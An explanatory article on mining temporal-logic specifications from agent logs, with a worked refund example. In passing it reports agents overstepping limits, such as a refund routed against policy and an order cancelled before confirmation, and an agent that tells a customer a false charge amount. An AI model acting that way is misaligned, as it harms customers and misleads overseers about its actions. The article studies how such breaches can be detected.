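# Mining temporal specifications from the logs of language-model agents

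## Inferring rules from records of what a program did

A specification states how a system should behave, precisely enough to check the system against it. For example, a program's specification might include "open a file before reading from it", and a customer-service agent's might include "do not pay a refund before checking who the customer is". Specification mining automatically infers such statements from evidence about the system, most often records of what it did while running. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025) reviewed 110 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* and found that miners work from recorded executions, source code, or earlier specifications, including informal ones in English. Recorded executions are the natural place to start for an agent built on a language model, because no source code specifies its choices.

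Developers mostly do not write specifications by hand. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* (Lemieux and Beschastnikh, 2015) says that the work is tedious and the result goes out of date as the system changes. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002), which introduced the term, points out that the effort is also hard to justify for rules specific to one program. A rule such as "never follow a null pointer" applies to every program in a language, but a rule about one program's own data structures may be useful only there, and few people know those structures well enough to state it. Hand-written specifications also contain mistakes. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) cites faulty ones in the Linux kernel that led to exploitable vulnerabilities.

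Germiniani and colleagues list three uses for mined rules. Engineers can compare them with the original specification to check whether the design is missing anything, use them to look for unexpected behaviour caused by design errors or malicious code, and keep them as documentation. In each case the mined rules describe what the system does, and a person must judge what it should do. Mined rules can replace a missing specification only if we assume that the system's usual behaviour is what its makers wanted.

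### Protocols mined from X11 programs

Ammons and colleagues explicitly assumed that most of a working program's calls to a library are probably correct, since the program has presumably passed some tests. A tool that finds the common pattern will then find the correct one, even if some of the programs contain bugs. Their example is a network server that uses sockets, the endpoints through which programs exchange data. The server should create a socket, prepare it, accept connections, serve each one and close the socket, but one early exit skips the close. If the condition for that exit is rare, nearly every recorded run shows the correct protocol. A verification tool can then check every path through the program against the mined protocol and find the bug that testing missed.

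Formally, let I be the set of all possible interaction records, C ⊆ I the correct ones, and T ⊆ I a training set whose records are not marked as correct or incorrect. The task is to find a state machine that generates exactly C. But if T may contain errors, any T is compatible with any C, so the data give no basis for choosing C. Ammons and colleagues therefore assumed a probability distribution over records that gives correct ones high probability and incorrect ones low probability, and learned an approximation of it. This makes frequency a proxy for correctness, and their project page, *Specification Mining*, describes the procedure as taking a "vote" on what the common behaviour is.

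The tool has four parts:

1. A tracer records every call to the library, with its arguments and return value.
2. A dependence annotator links each call that creates or changes an object to the later calls that use it. Preparing socket 7, for instance, depends on the call that returned socket 7. An expert has to list, once per library, which arguments change objects and which use them.
3. A scenario extractor starts from a kind of call that the user picks, gathers a limited number of related calls before and after it, and replaces concrete values with standard names. Connections number 8 and 10 in the same run then look alike.
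4. An automaton learner builds a state machine whose transitions carry frequencies, and a component named the corer deletes the transitions that are seldom part of a run. A person can inspect what remains.

Ammons and colleagues tried their miner on programs for X11, a windowing system, focusing on how the programs cut and paste. A manual states in English the rule that a program claiming ownership of the current selection must pass along the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. One of the three researchers ran each program for a few minutes, cutting and pasting. The miner failed to discover the rule when trained on the records of all the programs, because there were few records and several of them violated the rule.

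An expert took the programs one at a time, checked each new record against the rule mined so far, and inspected every failure. Of the 16 programs, one supplied the starting rule, four passed without inspection, six failed only because the rule mined so far was too narrow, and five violated the manual's rule. Two of those five had bugs. The other three used the mechanism for their own communication protocol, and their violations were harmless. The final state machine had six states and nine edges and closely matched the English rule.

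This success came from the expert's work rather than the vote. The training set was too small for the corer, so the expert picked out the core of the machine by hand. When the researchers later compared the two, the corer and the expert disagreed on five of 27 states. The expert could also use the manual to tell a bug from an overly narrow rule, but a developer without a specification has no such reference.

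Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues from about the same time, infers likely invariants. These are conditions on a program's variables, such as x < y on entry to a procedure, that held there in every recorded execution. Ammons and colleagues regarded the two approaches as complementary, since Daikon infers conditions on values at one point in a program and their approach infers rules about the order of calls.

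Later miners often start from runs that someone has sorted into good and bad, and look for a rule that is true of the good runs and false of the bad ones. Sorting helps, but with few runs the results can still be odd. Kouteili and colleagues tested their miner on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal and must avoid holes. From two runs that reached the goal and two that ended in a hole, the miner inferred that the player must never move upwards. This rule separates the four runs, but a controller that followed it walked straight down into a hole. Kouteili and colleagues added that failure to the bad runs and mined again, which gave a rule against entering two of the three holes. After they added one more failure, the rule covered all three.

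### A notation for rules about order

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual notation for rules about the order of events. Its standard form concerns infinite sequences, which suits a server that should never stop. A logged run does stop, and for such runs there is LTLf, which keeps the same syntax and reads it on finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out its meaning in full. For an event log the definitions come down to the following. A run (or trace) is a sequence of positions from first to last, with one event at each. An event name such as R is true at the positions where that event occurs. The symbols ¬ and → mean "not" and "if … then", and four operators refer to time:

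- X φ ("next") is true at a position if there is a next position and φ is true there. At the last position it is false, whatever φ is.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later position up to the end.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true if φ holds at every position before the first one at which ψ is true, or, where ψ never becomes true, all the way to the end.

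A formula is true of a run if it is true at the first position.

A precedence rule has the form (¬B) W A, "no B before A", where W is the weak "until" operator. If R is a refund and V is an identity check, a run satisfies (¬R) W V if no refund occurs before the first identity check, or if no refund occurs at all. The rule uses W because the ordinary "until", written U, requires its second part to come true at some point. With U, a session in which the customer only asked about opening hours would break the rule because it had no identity check. After one check, the rule allows any number of refunds.

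A response rule has the form G(A → F B), which means that every A is eventually followed by a B. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses G(search → F cite) for an agent that must cite something after each search. Lemieux and Beschastnikh put an X before the F, so that the B must come strictly later. The two versions are equivalent when each position holds one event and A and B differ. A refund without a check breaks the precedence rule immediately, but a missing citation breaks the response rule only when the run ends, because the citation may still come until then. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check response rules after the run has finished.

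Some formulas change meaning when runs are finite. On an infinite run, G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ is true at the last position. The response rule keeps its meaning on finite runs, which is one reason it is so common in work on logs.

One way to mine rules is to fill in templates like these. Lemieux and Beschastnikh's tool Texada takes a template such as (¬y) W x and tries the event names in the log in place of x and y. From four short runs of a queue, it returned four rules. Three of them are that creating the queue comes first, and the fourth is that nothing leaves the queue before something has entered it, which is how a queue should work. On 87 runs of a stack, a structure where programs push items on and pop them off, the same template showed that no run contained a push before the first pop. Nobody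 designs a stack to work that way. This result is a habit, a regularity in the log that nobody requires, but it has the same form as the rule about the queue.

### What an agent's log holds

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a message or requests a tool call, and software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The log of a session is thus a list of messages. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Automata from Agent Traces*, where each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and content. Elkoussy and Perez keep the tool calls and store each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, also store the state behind the tools, such as which customer owns an order,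 because the calls and their results do not always show it.

So far this looks much like the record of library calls that Ammons and colleagues worked from. One difference is that agent logs contain free text. A customer may approve an action by writing "yes, go ahead", and a tool may return a paragraph of prose where a library function would return a number. *MENTOR* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls against temporal rules, has its users declare beforehand what to extract from such text. They define a schema for each kind of request, which the system then handles as a pseudo tool call, and a fixed set of labels for what tools report in prose.

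A conventional program usually takes the same path when it gets the same input. A language model produces a probability distribution over the next piece of text, and the software commonly samples from it, so the same request can lead to different procedures. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, with identical prompts and identical final answers. In one run the agent searched the files and read them, while in the other it made no retrieval call at all. When a step is missing from a log, the cause therefore need not be an unusual input that triggered a different branch of the code. A rule can hold in ten runs and fail in the eleventh even though nobody has changed anything.

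Operators swap models and rewrite prompts, and it is not obvious how far rules mined before such a change still apply afterward. Kamath and colleagues measured how well agents followed the policies of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Without any guardrail, which is a check that allows or blocks an agent's action while it runs, conformance was 77.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.7% with GPT-5, and about 38% on average with open-weight models.

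Cho and colleagues built a single state machine from the runs of four models on τ²-bench, a successor to that benchmark, and it could follow every event in each model's runs. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. This result is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem to conflict. The machine records which events may directly follow which across all four models combined, and models can share all of these transitions while differing widely in how often they skip a check.

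Agents often have a written English policy in their instructions, and translating it into formal rules is an alternative to mining logs. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the field's bottleneck and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. That result covers one benchmark and one target language, and Kamath and colleagues found that frontier models can translate policies into the rule language of the researchers' own system. Mining avoids the translation, but the runs it learns from include the agent's breaches of the policy. In one τ-bench task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which its instructions expressly prohibited.

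### Ten refund runs

The τ-bench retail policy requires the agent to establish who the user is before it does anything else. A much smaller log, invented for illustration, has the same flavour. A shop's agent handles refund requests, and its alphabet, the finite set of event names that a miner works with, has five members: V (verify identity), L (look up order), C (customer confirms), R (refund) and N (send note). Ten sessions produced these runs:

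| Runs | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | V L C R N | Refund after check and confirmation |
| 5, 10 | V L N | No refund |
| 7 | L C R N | Refund without an identity check; customer content |
| 8, 9 | V L R N | Refund without confirmation; customers complained |

The company intends two rules, "no R before V" and "no R before C", or in symbols (¬R) W V and (¬R) W C. Run 7 breaks the first, and runs 8 and 9 break the second. Runs 5 and 10 satisfy both, but only because they contain no refund, so they aren't evidence that the agent handles refunds carefully.

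Only the customers in runs 8 and 9 complained. The customer in run 7 got the money and had no reason to report that the agent never asked who they were. Run 7 therefore counts as good if the company labels runs by customer satisfaction, but bad if it labels them by whether the agent followed procedure.

The log also contains regularities that the company never asked for. A note follows every refund, so G(R → F N) is true of all ten runs. An order lookup precedes every refund, so (¬R) W L is also true of all ten. Both formulas hold in more runs than either rule the company intends.

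The letters leave out important details. Kamath and colleagues' version of the identity rule requires that the user lookup succeeded and that this user owns the order. If V stood for the call alone, a failed check would count as a successful one. C comes from a customer's message rather than a tool call, so a person or a program had to read the message and decide that it amounted to a yes before C could appear in the sequence.

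## Turning an agent's log into a sequence of events

A miner works on event names, so someone has to decide which events exist before mining starts. If two runs differ in the log but are converted to the same sequence of event names, every LTLf formula has the same value on both, because its truth depends only on the names and their order. No rule over those names can therefore allow one run and forbid the other, and collecting more runs does not change this.

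The mapping from log messages to events is the abstraction function. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, a paper on checking agents against given temporal rules, define it under the name "labelling function":

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

Here I is the set of inputs the agent can receive, O is the set of outputs it can produce, and P is a set of propositions such as "the customer has confirmed". The function takes the whole history of inputs and outputs and returns the propositions that are true now. It needs the history because a customer's "yes" confirms a refund only if the agent has just offered one. Several propositions may be true at once, but the refund log is simpler and has exactly one event at each position.

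### Fixed rules over tool-call fields

The simplest abstraction function is a short program that reads the structured fields of each message. Cho and colleagues, for example, name events by the message's role and the tool. The program always gives the same output for the same log and takes very little compute. It can also read the result of a call, so that V appears only when the identity check succeeded. But someone has to write a new one for each set of tools, and it cannot determine whether a customer has agreed to something in a paragraph of prose.

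The fields that the program keeps determine which faults are visible. Suppose a customer confirms a refund for order 17 and the agent refunds order 18:

| In the log | Tool name alone | With the order number |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check succeeds | V | V |
| Agent looks up order 17 | L | L(17) |
| Customer agrees to a refund of order 17 | C | C(17) |
| Agent refunds order 18 | R | R(18) |
| Agent sends a note about order 18 | N | N(18) |

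The middle column is V L C R N, the same sequence as in five runs that went well, so a miner that uses only tool names finds no fault. If each event also includes the order number, the company's rule becomes "for every order x, no refund of x before a confirmation of x", or (¬R(x)) W C(x). This rule holds for order 17, which nobody refunded, but fails for order 18 at the refund, because no confirmation of that order came first.

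Attaching the order number to each letter would give every order its own letters, and most of them would occur only once. It is better to cut the run into one sequence per order and then drop the number. Order 17 gives V L C and order 18 gives V R N, where the identity check appears in both because it concerns the customer. The old rule (¬R) W C now fails on the sequence for order 18. Ammons and colleagues did much the same when they replaced concrete socket numbers with standard names. The shorter sequences cannot capture a rule that spans orders, such as "at most one refund per session". The program must also work out which order the "yes" was about. Customers seldom type the number, so the program has to take it from the agent's preceding question.

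### Events named by a language model

Some logs have few useful fields. An agent that works in a command shell, for example, has one tool and can type anything into it. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, have a language model invent the events. They worked with HackingBuddyGPT, an agent for penetration testing, which logs in to a vulnerable Linux machine as an ordinary user and tries to gain administrator rights. Their abstraction has three stages:

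1. The language model reads the steps of all the runs in batches and proposes categories. One category describes what the agent did. Another describes what came back, combining its value and its target, as in EXPLOITABLE_FILE.
2. The batches produce overlapping names, so the model gets the full list and merges those with similar meanings.
3. The model goes through each run again and gives every step one pair of categories from the merged list.

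The Alergia algorithm then uses the sequences to learn a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition. Each event pairs an action with its result, so a successful identity check and a failed one would get different names without anyone having to foresee the difference.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues collected 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run, and used DeepSeek V4 Flash as both the agent and the labeller. On one machine, a faulty setting lets the ordinary user run any command as administrator, and one standard command reveals this. In the learned chain, the agent exploited the discovery at once in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. A single log would not show this pattern, and the raw commands vary too much to count directly.

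They did not measure how often the labels were right, but their use of the chains to guide smaller models gives some indirect evidence. Ministral-14b gained administrator rights in 1 of 60 attempts unaided, and in 23 of 60 in the most successful set-up, where a program followed each attempt through the chain and suggested one next command at a time. Ministral-8b went from 3 successes to 17. The small models labelled their own steps during these attempts, so the labels must have been good enough to locate an attempt in the chain fairly often. But the program also supplied concrete commands from the earlier runs and discouraged repetition, so the gain cannot be credited to the labels alone.

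*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the setting closest to the refund log. Lin, Yu and colleagues test customer-service agents through the chat window alone. A language model reads all the conversations, writes one shared list of labels, and labels each turn with a user action and an agent activity. For example, "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label.

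Merging events under one label is useful, but it can erase a distinction that a rule depends on. If a labeller gave "agent asks for confirmation" and "customer confirms" the same label, an agent that asked and then paid without waiting would appear to have obtained confirmation. Lin and colleagues use separate labels for requesting a confirmation and for completing the action. This distinction matters because, in one of their tests, a retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking the customer to confirm.

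Chat text is also a weak source of events because it records what the agent claims. In another test, the same retail agent charged a gift card $8.01 but told the customer that the payment was $7.01, so events taken from the conversation would contain the wrong amount. Tool calls are the better source where they are available, and a language model is needed only to interpret what people write.

### Predicate trees learned from the runs

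In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) learn the abstraction function from the agent's runs, without using a language model. At each tool call, their software records the tool, its arguments and results, and a snapshot of variables the developer has selected, such as whether the tests have passed or how many files the agent has written. A tree of yes-or-no conditions, or predicates, then sorts the snapshots into abstract states, one per leaf. The events are the tool calls that lead from state to state.

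The tree grows by choosing, at each node, the predicate that best predicts the next tool call. For a set of snapshots B and a predicate π that splits it into B_true and B_false, the information gain is

IG(B, π) = H(A | B) − Σ_b (|B_b| / |B|) · H(A | B_b)

where b is true or false, A is the next tool call and H is its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is zero when the next call is always the same and grows as it becomes harder to predict. A branch stops growing when no predicate gains more than a set minimum.

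The refund log illustrates this criterion. In each of its ten runs, there is one moment when the agent has looked up the order and is about to make its next tool call. That call is a refund in eight runs and a note in two, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. The predicate "the customer has confirmed" separates six runs, all followed by a refund, from four runs, two followed by a refund and two by a note. The remaining entropy is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits, a gain of 0.32 bits. The predicate "the agent has verified the identity" separates only run 7 from the rest and gains 0.03 bits.

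With these two predicates, the tree splits on confirmation. Splitting again on the identity check gains nothing, because all six confirmed runs continue with a refund and the agent had checked the identity in all four unconfirmed runs. Run 7, the refund without an identity check, therefore shares a leaf with five proper refunds, and no rule based on these leaves can distinguish them. The same problem arises whenever an agent issues refunds regardless of whether it has checked the identity. The check then does not predict the agent's next call, so the criterion discards the distinction that the company cares about. Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead predict whether a run goes on to violate a given property, but this requires already having the property.

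Their software builds a Markov decision process from the leaves. This model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and tool call. Each probability is the observed share of times that the tool call led from the current state to that next state. A program called a model checker then calculates, for instance, the highest probability of success that any choice of tool calls could achieve.

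The design also includes a refinement loop. When a property fails, the software looks in the logged runs for the path that violates it. If no run supports one of the path's steps, the path may exist only because one leaf mixes unlike snapshots, so the software splits that leaf. Koohestani and colleagues have not yet built this loop. Their prototype learns a tree and rebuilds it periodically as new runs arrive.

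The researchers tried the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 ordinary runs by randomising the file operations, and 1,000 test runs with injected anomalies, such as extreme lengths, unbalanced numbers of reads and writes, or malformed paths. The software flagged runs that were improbable under the model. It detected anomalies in length and read-write balance, but raised many false alarms for balance, which they attribute to leaves that cover too many different situations. They give no rates, and a file agent with randomised operations is much simpler than a customer-service agent.

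### Amounts and other values

Suppose the company also forbids refunds above 100 dollars. Refunds of 60 and 160 dollars are both R, so no formula over the five letters can express the limit. If we replace R with one letter for refunds up to 100 dollars and another for larger refunds, the rule is that the second letter never occurs, but we must already know the limit to choose those letters.

A miner could instead look for the limit in the data. The trees of Koohestani and colleagues allow conditions such as "amount > θ", where θ is derived from the observed values, for example as the midpoint between two neighbouring ones. If the closest amounts on either side of the limit were 85 and 140 dollars, θ would be 112.50, which fits the log as well as 100 does. The tree would also use this condition only if the agent behaved differently above θ, so it would not find the limit if the agent ignored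 it and paid 160 dollars as readily as 60.

Kouteili and colleagues, whose FrozenLake example appeared in the previous section, approach values through a different logic. Their TSLf, or Temporal Stream Logic on finite runs, extends LTLf with two kinds of statement about data. An update such as [balance ← balance − amount] describes how a variable changes at the next step. A predicate such as limit < amount compares variables now. The miner has to discover the updates by itself:

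1. For each variable at each step, a program-synthesis solver searches for a function that turns earlier values into the new one. A change from 1 to 2 might be "add one", but it might also be "always return two".
2. The miner merges steps that one function can explain. Once the changes from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 join the group, only "add one" survives.
3. Where several updates still fit a step, the miner takes the one that fits most often across the log.
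4. It adds every equality and order comparison between variables of the same type. Each update or comparison is now simply true or false at a position, and an ordinary LTLf miner can take over.

The comparisons also help with the first example. If the log stores the confirmed and refunded order numbers as two variables, the candidates include "refunded = confirmed", which is false when the agent refunds order 18.

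Kouteili and colleagues tested their method on four small games, not on agent logs. On FrozenLake, with 24 runs, half good and half bad, controllers built from the mined rules won on all 50 test boards. None of the three imitation-learning methods they compared won on more than 42, even with 1,000 runs. They also tried a cruder method, which writes each number in binary and treats every bit as an event. It produced rules such as "bit 1 of x is eventually true", which fit the runs but contain no useful information about the game.

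Limits like the 100 dollars are still a problem. In blackjack, one strategy was to stop drawing cards at 17, but the miner could not discover that 17 mattered, so the researchers had to add the number to the runs as a constant. In the refund case, the method would work if each record included the applicable limit as a field, because "limit < amount" would then compare two variables. If the limit exists only in a policy document, someone has to supply it.

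Values that never vary in the log cause a related error. In another of the games, the player must walk around a cliff. When every training board had a cliff of height one, the mined rule described safe play on that board, and the controller won on only 17 of 50 boards of other sizes. The same error could arise from a shop's log in which every customer had returned a single item.

### What finer events cost

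Each distinction kept from the log divides the same runs among more letters, so the miner has fewer observations of each letter.

Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of obtaining a confirmation before any refund, whatever the amount. If eight refunds all share a single letter, the chance that the rule "no refund before a confirmation" shows no exception is 0.75⁸, or 10%. If the refunds are instead split into four size bands of two, each with its own letter, the chance of no exception is 56% for any one band and 96% for at least one of the four. The miner would then very probably report that the agent always obtains a confirmation before refunds of some particular size, even though it does not.

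The number of candidate rules also grows. Five letters give 20 ordered pairs for a precedence rule, and 96 letters give 9,120. The larger size is realistic, since Lin and colleagues obtained an average of 95.8 activities for a banking agent from 16 conversations of at most ten turns. These conversations contain at most 160 replies, so each activity occurred less than twice on average. That matters less for their purpose of finding places worth testing, but it is far too little to support a rule about what always happens.

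Koohestani and colleagues guard against the problem by requiring a minimum information gain, and they propose limiting the tree's depth and number of leaves. For the refund log, a sensible compromise is to keep the five letters, split runs by order, and add a distinction only when it is needed to express a requirement that someone suspects, such as a refund limit.

### How often the labels are right

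When a language model identifies the events, its mistakes are recorded in the log as if they had happened. Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six models judge single propositions, using logs from agents in three simulated settings: a delivery problem with one truck and 20 packages (IPC-Trucks) and text games about cooking (TextWorld) and school science (ScienceWorld). They took the correct answers from fixed rules that read the true state of each simulation.

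| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The setting affects labeling much more than the choice of model does. On the truck problem, the largest models did no better than the smallest, possibly because several of its rules depend on facts that no single action shows, such as whether an area of the truck is still free. Which order a customer agreed to is the same kind of fact. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may label better, but these figures give no sign that size alone would solve the problem.

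Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of finding violations in the logs. In the first, a language model read the log and the rules in English and named the violations. In the second, a language model labelled only the individual propositions, and a program checked the temporal formulas. The second method was more accurate, and even small labelling models combined with the program beat the largest models working alone. Giving the models working alone the correct propositions at every step did not reliably help, so much of their difficulty was in reasoning about time.

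A controlled test supports this explanation. The researchers generated lists of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether A occurs and B occurs later. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated A and B, and they answered almost at random at larger distances. Frontier models handled this pattern well but failed in the same way on a more complicated formula with many branches. For mining, this suggests using a language model to name events and an algorithm to work out their order.

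The probability that a whole log is labeled correctly can be much lower than the accuracy on single labels. In the refund log, V, L, R and N come from tool calls, and only C, which records whether the customer agreed, needs a language model. Eight runs contain a refund, so the model must make this decision eight times. If it is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all eight decisions are correct with probability 0.85. At 78% accuracy, the probability is 0.14.

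A labelling error can hide a real violation of a mined rule or create a false one. If the labeller records a confirmation in run 8 that the customer never gave, a real violation disappears and the agent looks more careful than it was. If it misses the confirmation in run 1, V L C R N becomes V L R N, which counts as a violation. A miner that accepts only rules without exceptions would already reject the rule because of the real violations, and this false one would be enough on its own. A miner that tolerates some exceptions would have to count one more. Run 1 would also have the same sequence as runs 8 and 9, whose customers complained, so no formula could separate the satisfied customer's run from the other two.

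More data reduces the effect of random errors, provided the miner tolerates exceptions, but it does not help with systematic ones. A labeller that never recognises "sounds good" as a yes will make the same mistake in every run that contains the phrase, and the miner cannot distinguish that regularity from something the agent did.

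## Counting how often a candidate rule holds

Once each run is a sequence of event names, a miner can fill in rule templates, as Texada does, and count how often each resulting rule holds. This template mining has four steps:

1. Choose a template, such as (¬y) W x, in which x and y are the blanks.
2. Fill the blanks with every combination of event names. Each result is a candidate rule.
3. Check every candidate on every run.
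4. Rank the candidates by support and confidence, and keep those above a threshold.

The support of a rule is the number of runs in which its condition arises and the agent could therefore break the rule. The confidence is the share of those runs in which the rule holds. For "no R before V", the condition is a refund, and eight of the ten refund runs contain one, so the support is 8. Only run 7 breaks the rule, so the confidence is 7/8, or 0.875. Including all ten runs would give 0.9, because the two runs without a refund would count as runs in which the rule holds.

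With five events, the precedence template and the response template G(x → F y) have 20 candidates each. These are five of the 40:

| Candidate | Support | Runs in which it holds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No R before L | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| An N follows every R | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| No R before V (intended) | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| An R follows every L | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| No R before C (intended) | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |

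With a threshold of 0.85, the miner keeps the identity rule but drops the confirmation rule. It also keeps the rules about the order lookup and the note, which may only describe habits. Of the 40 candidates, 12 pass, and the company intends only one of those 12, the identity rule.

Lowering the threshold to 0.75 brings back the confirmation rule along with four others. One of these, "an R follows every L", would require the agent to pay every customer whose order it looked up. No threshold keeps the confirmation rule and excludes this one, because a threshold selects rules only by how often the agent obeyed them.

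### Rules that no run could have broken

Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool D that deletes a customer's account, but never called it in the ten sessions. If the analyst takes the alphabet from the list of tools, "no D before V" holds in all ten runs. So does "an R follows every D", which would require a refund after every deletion. Ten candidates across the two templates have D as their condition, and all of them are vacuous rules, which hold only because their condition never occurs in the log. Each has a support of zero and an undefined confidence, since calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

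A careless count can give a rule support from runs in which its condition never occurs. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) considers measuring support by the number of positions in a run at which the inner part of a formula is true. For "a q follows every p", the run p p p q then scores 4, as it should. But the run r r r r also scores 4, because an "if … then" statement is true wherever its condition is false.

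Their tool Texada therefore counts only the positions at which the rule could have failed. They call this number the "support potential" and use "support" for the number of those positions that passed, which differs from the terms used here. Users can remove vacuous rules by requiring a support of at least one. Lemieux and Beschastnikh explain that these counts are exact for "a b follows every a" but only approximate for other templates.

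Removing vacuous rules is sensible, but it leaves no rules for tools that the agent never used. Those tools may include the most dangerous ones, and someone has to write the rules for them by hand.

Texada's main contribution was to accept any LTL formula as a template, whereas earlier miners had a fixed list. It also comes with 67 ready-made templates. Lemieux and Beschastnikh tried it on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. From five one-minute runs and the template G(x → ¬y), Texada found that no two neighbours ever ate at the same time, as a correct solution requires, and that a philosopher who was eating was not hungry or thinking.

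Texada can check a candidate rule in two ways. One reads each run position by position and can produce the counts. The other first stores a list of positions for each event name and jumps between them, which is faster but doesn't give support or confidence. With the faster method, Texada took 59 seconds on twenty runs of 10,000 events each, with 980 distinct events. Synoptic, a miner built for a few specific templates, took 69 seconds.

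### Tolerating violations in large logs

*Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues, 2006) applied template mining to the Windows kernel. Its strict template, (PS)*, requires P and S to alternate, as when a program repeatedly acquires and releases a lock.

Perracotta checks all pairs of events in one pass through the log, rather than one pass per pair. It keeps a table with one row and one column per event name, where each cell holds the current state of a small state machine for that pair. Reading an event X can change only the cells in X's row and column, so a pass over a log of L events with n event names takes time proportional to nL.

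An earlier version of Perracotta dropped a rule at the first violation. On large programs this lost rules that mattered, because programmers sometimes forget to release a lock, and a recording may start halfway through or omit which lock a call refers to. The later version cuts the sequence for each pair of events P and S into pieces, each consisting of one or more Ps followed by one or more Ss. The satisfaction rate is the share of pieces that are exactly PS. If P and S alternate n times and three unmatched Ps follow, the rate is n/(n + 1), because leftover Ps count as one failure however many there are. The user then sets a threshold for the rate, which loses good rules if it is too high and lets in useless ones if it is too low.

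Yang and colleagues found 56 interesting rules for Windows, many of which Microsoft's own driver-checking tool already enforced. Checking the kernel rules with a program verifier led them to a previously unknown bug. No comparable tool exists for checking a language model's choices.

Strict alternation is also a poor fit for an agent because it requires a refund after every identity check. Runs 5 and 10, which have a check but no refund, therefore break the pattern, as does run 7. V and R alternate in only 7 of 10 runs, while the precedence rule has a confidence of 0.875.

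The researchers had to filter a much longer list to reach 56 rules. One filter scores how similar the two event names are. *Presentation of Perracotta* (Xia, 2006) gives the formula as 2w/(w_P + w_S), where w is the number of words the names share, and w_P and w_S are the number of words in each name. This works for kernel functions, where names such as "acquire lock" and "release lock" share a word and score 0.5. An agent's tools might have names such as "verify identity" and "issue refund", which share no words and score zero. The filter would then put the company's identity rule at the bottom of the list.

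### Rules about several events

Perracotta builds longer rules by joining short ones. If A alternates with B, B with C, and A with C, it joins them into the chain A, B, C. According to the University of Virginia's *Perracotta* project page, this method produced a state machine with 24 states for the part of the JBoss application server that manages transactions. Lo, Khoo and Liu (2008), in *Mining Past-Time Temporal Rules*, object that joining short rules can miss some long ones and create others that the log does not support.

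Their own miner looks directly for long rules of the form "whenever the events in one series occur, the events in another series have already occurred". For example, whenever a cash machine dispenses money, someone has already inserted a card and entered a PIN, and the machine has checked the balance. With one event on each side, the rule is G(a → X⁻¹F⁻¹ b), where X⁻¹ means "at the previous position" and F⁻¹ means "now or earlier". If a and b are different events and each position has one event, this is equivalent to the precedence rule (¬a) W b.

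Long series create far too many candidates to check one by one, but two facts allow the miner to skip most of them:

- Adding events to the condition can't raise the support. If few runs contain a refund, no more can contain a refund followed by a note.
- Adding events to the required history can't raise the confidence. In the refund log, V precedes 7 of 8 refunds, and V, L and C in that order precede only 5 of 8.

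When a candidate falls below a threshold, the miner can therefore skip all its extensions. Lo and colleagues ran the miner on 23 runs of the JBoss security component, which contained 4,115 events, 60 of them distinct. With thresholds of 15 runs for support and 90% for confidence, it returned four rules within 2.5 seconds. One has a condition of five calls and a history of twelve. Roughly, it means that before any part of the program asks for a user's credentials, the server has read the login settings, carried out the login and attached the user's identity to the session. On the transaction component, with thresholds of 25 runs and 90%, the miner returned 36 rules.

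These lists are short partly because the miner deletes a rule if a longer one contains all its events in the same order and has the same support and confidence. This suits a programmer who wants to understand a system, but it can leave a worse rule for enforcement. In the refund log, "V before every R" has a support of 8 and a confidence of 0.875. "V then L, before every R followed by N" has the same support and confidence, so the miner deletes the first rule and keeps the second. The remaining rule combines the identity check with two steps that are only habits. It also applies only once the agent has sent the note, which is too late to stop the refund.

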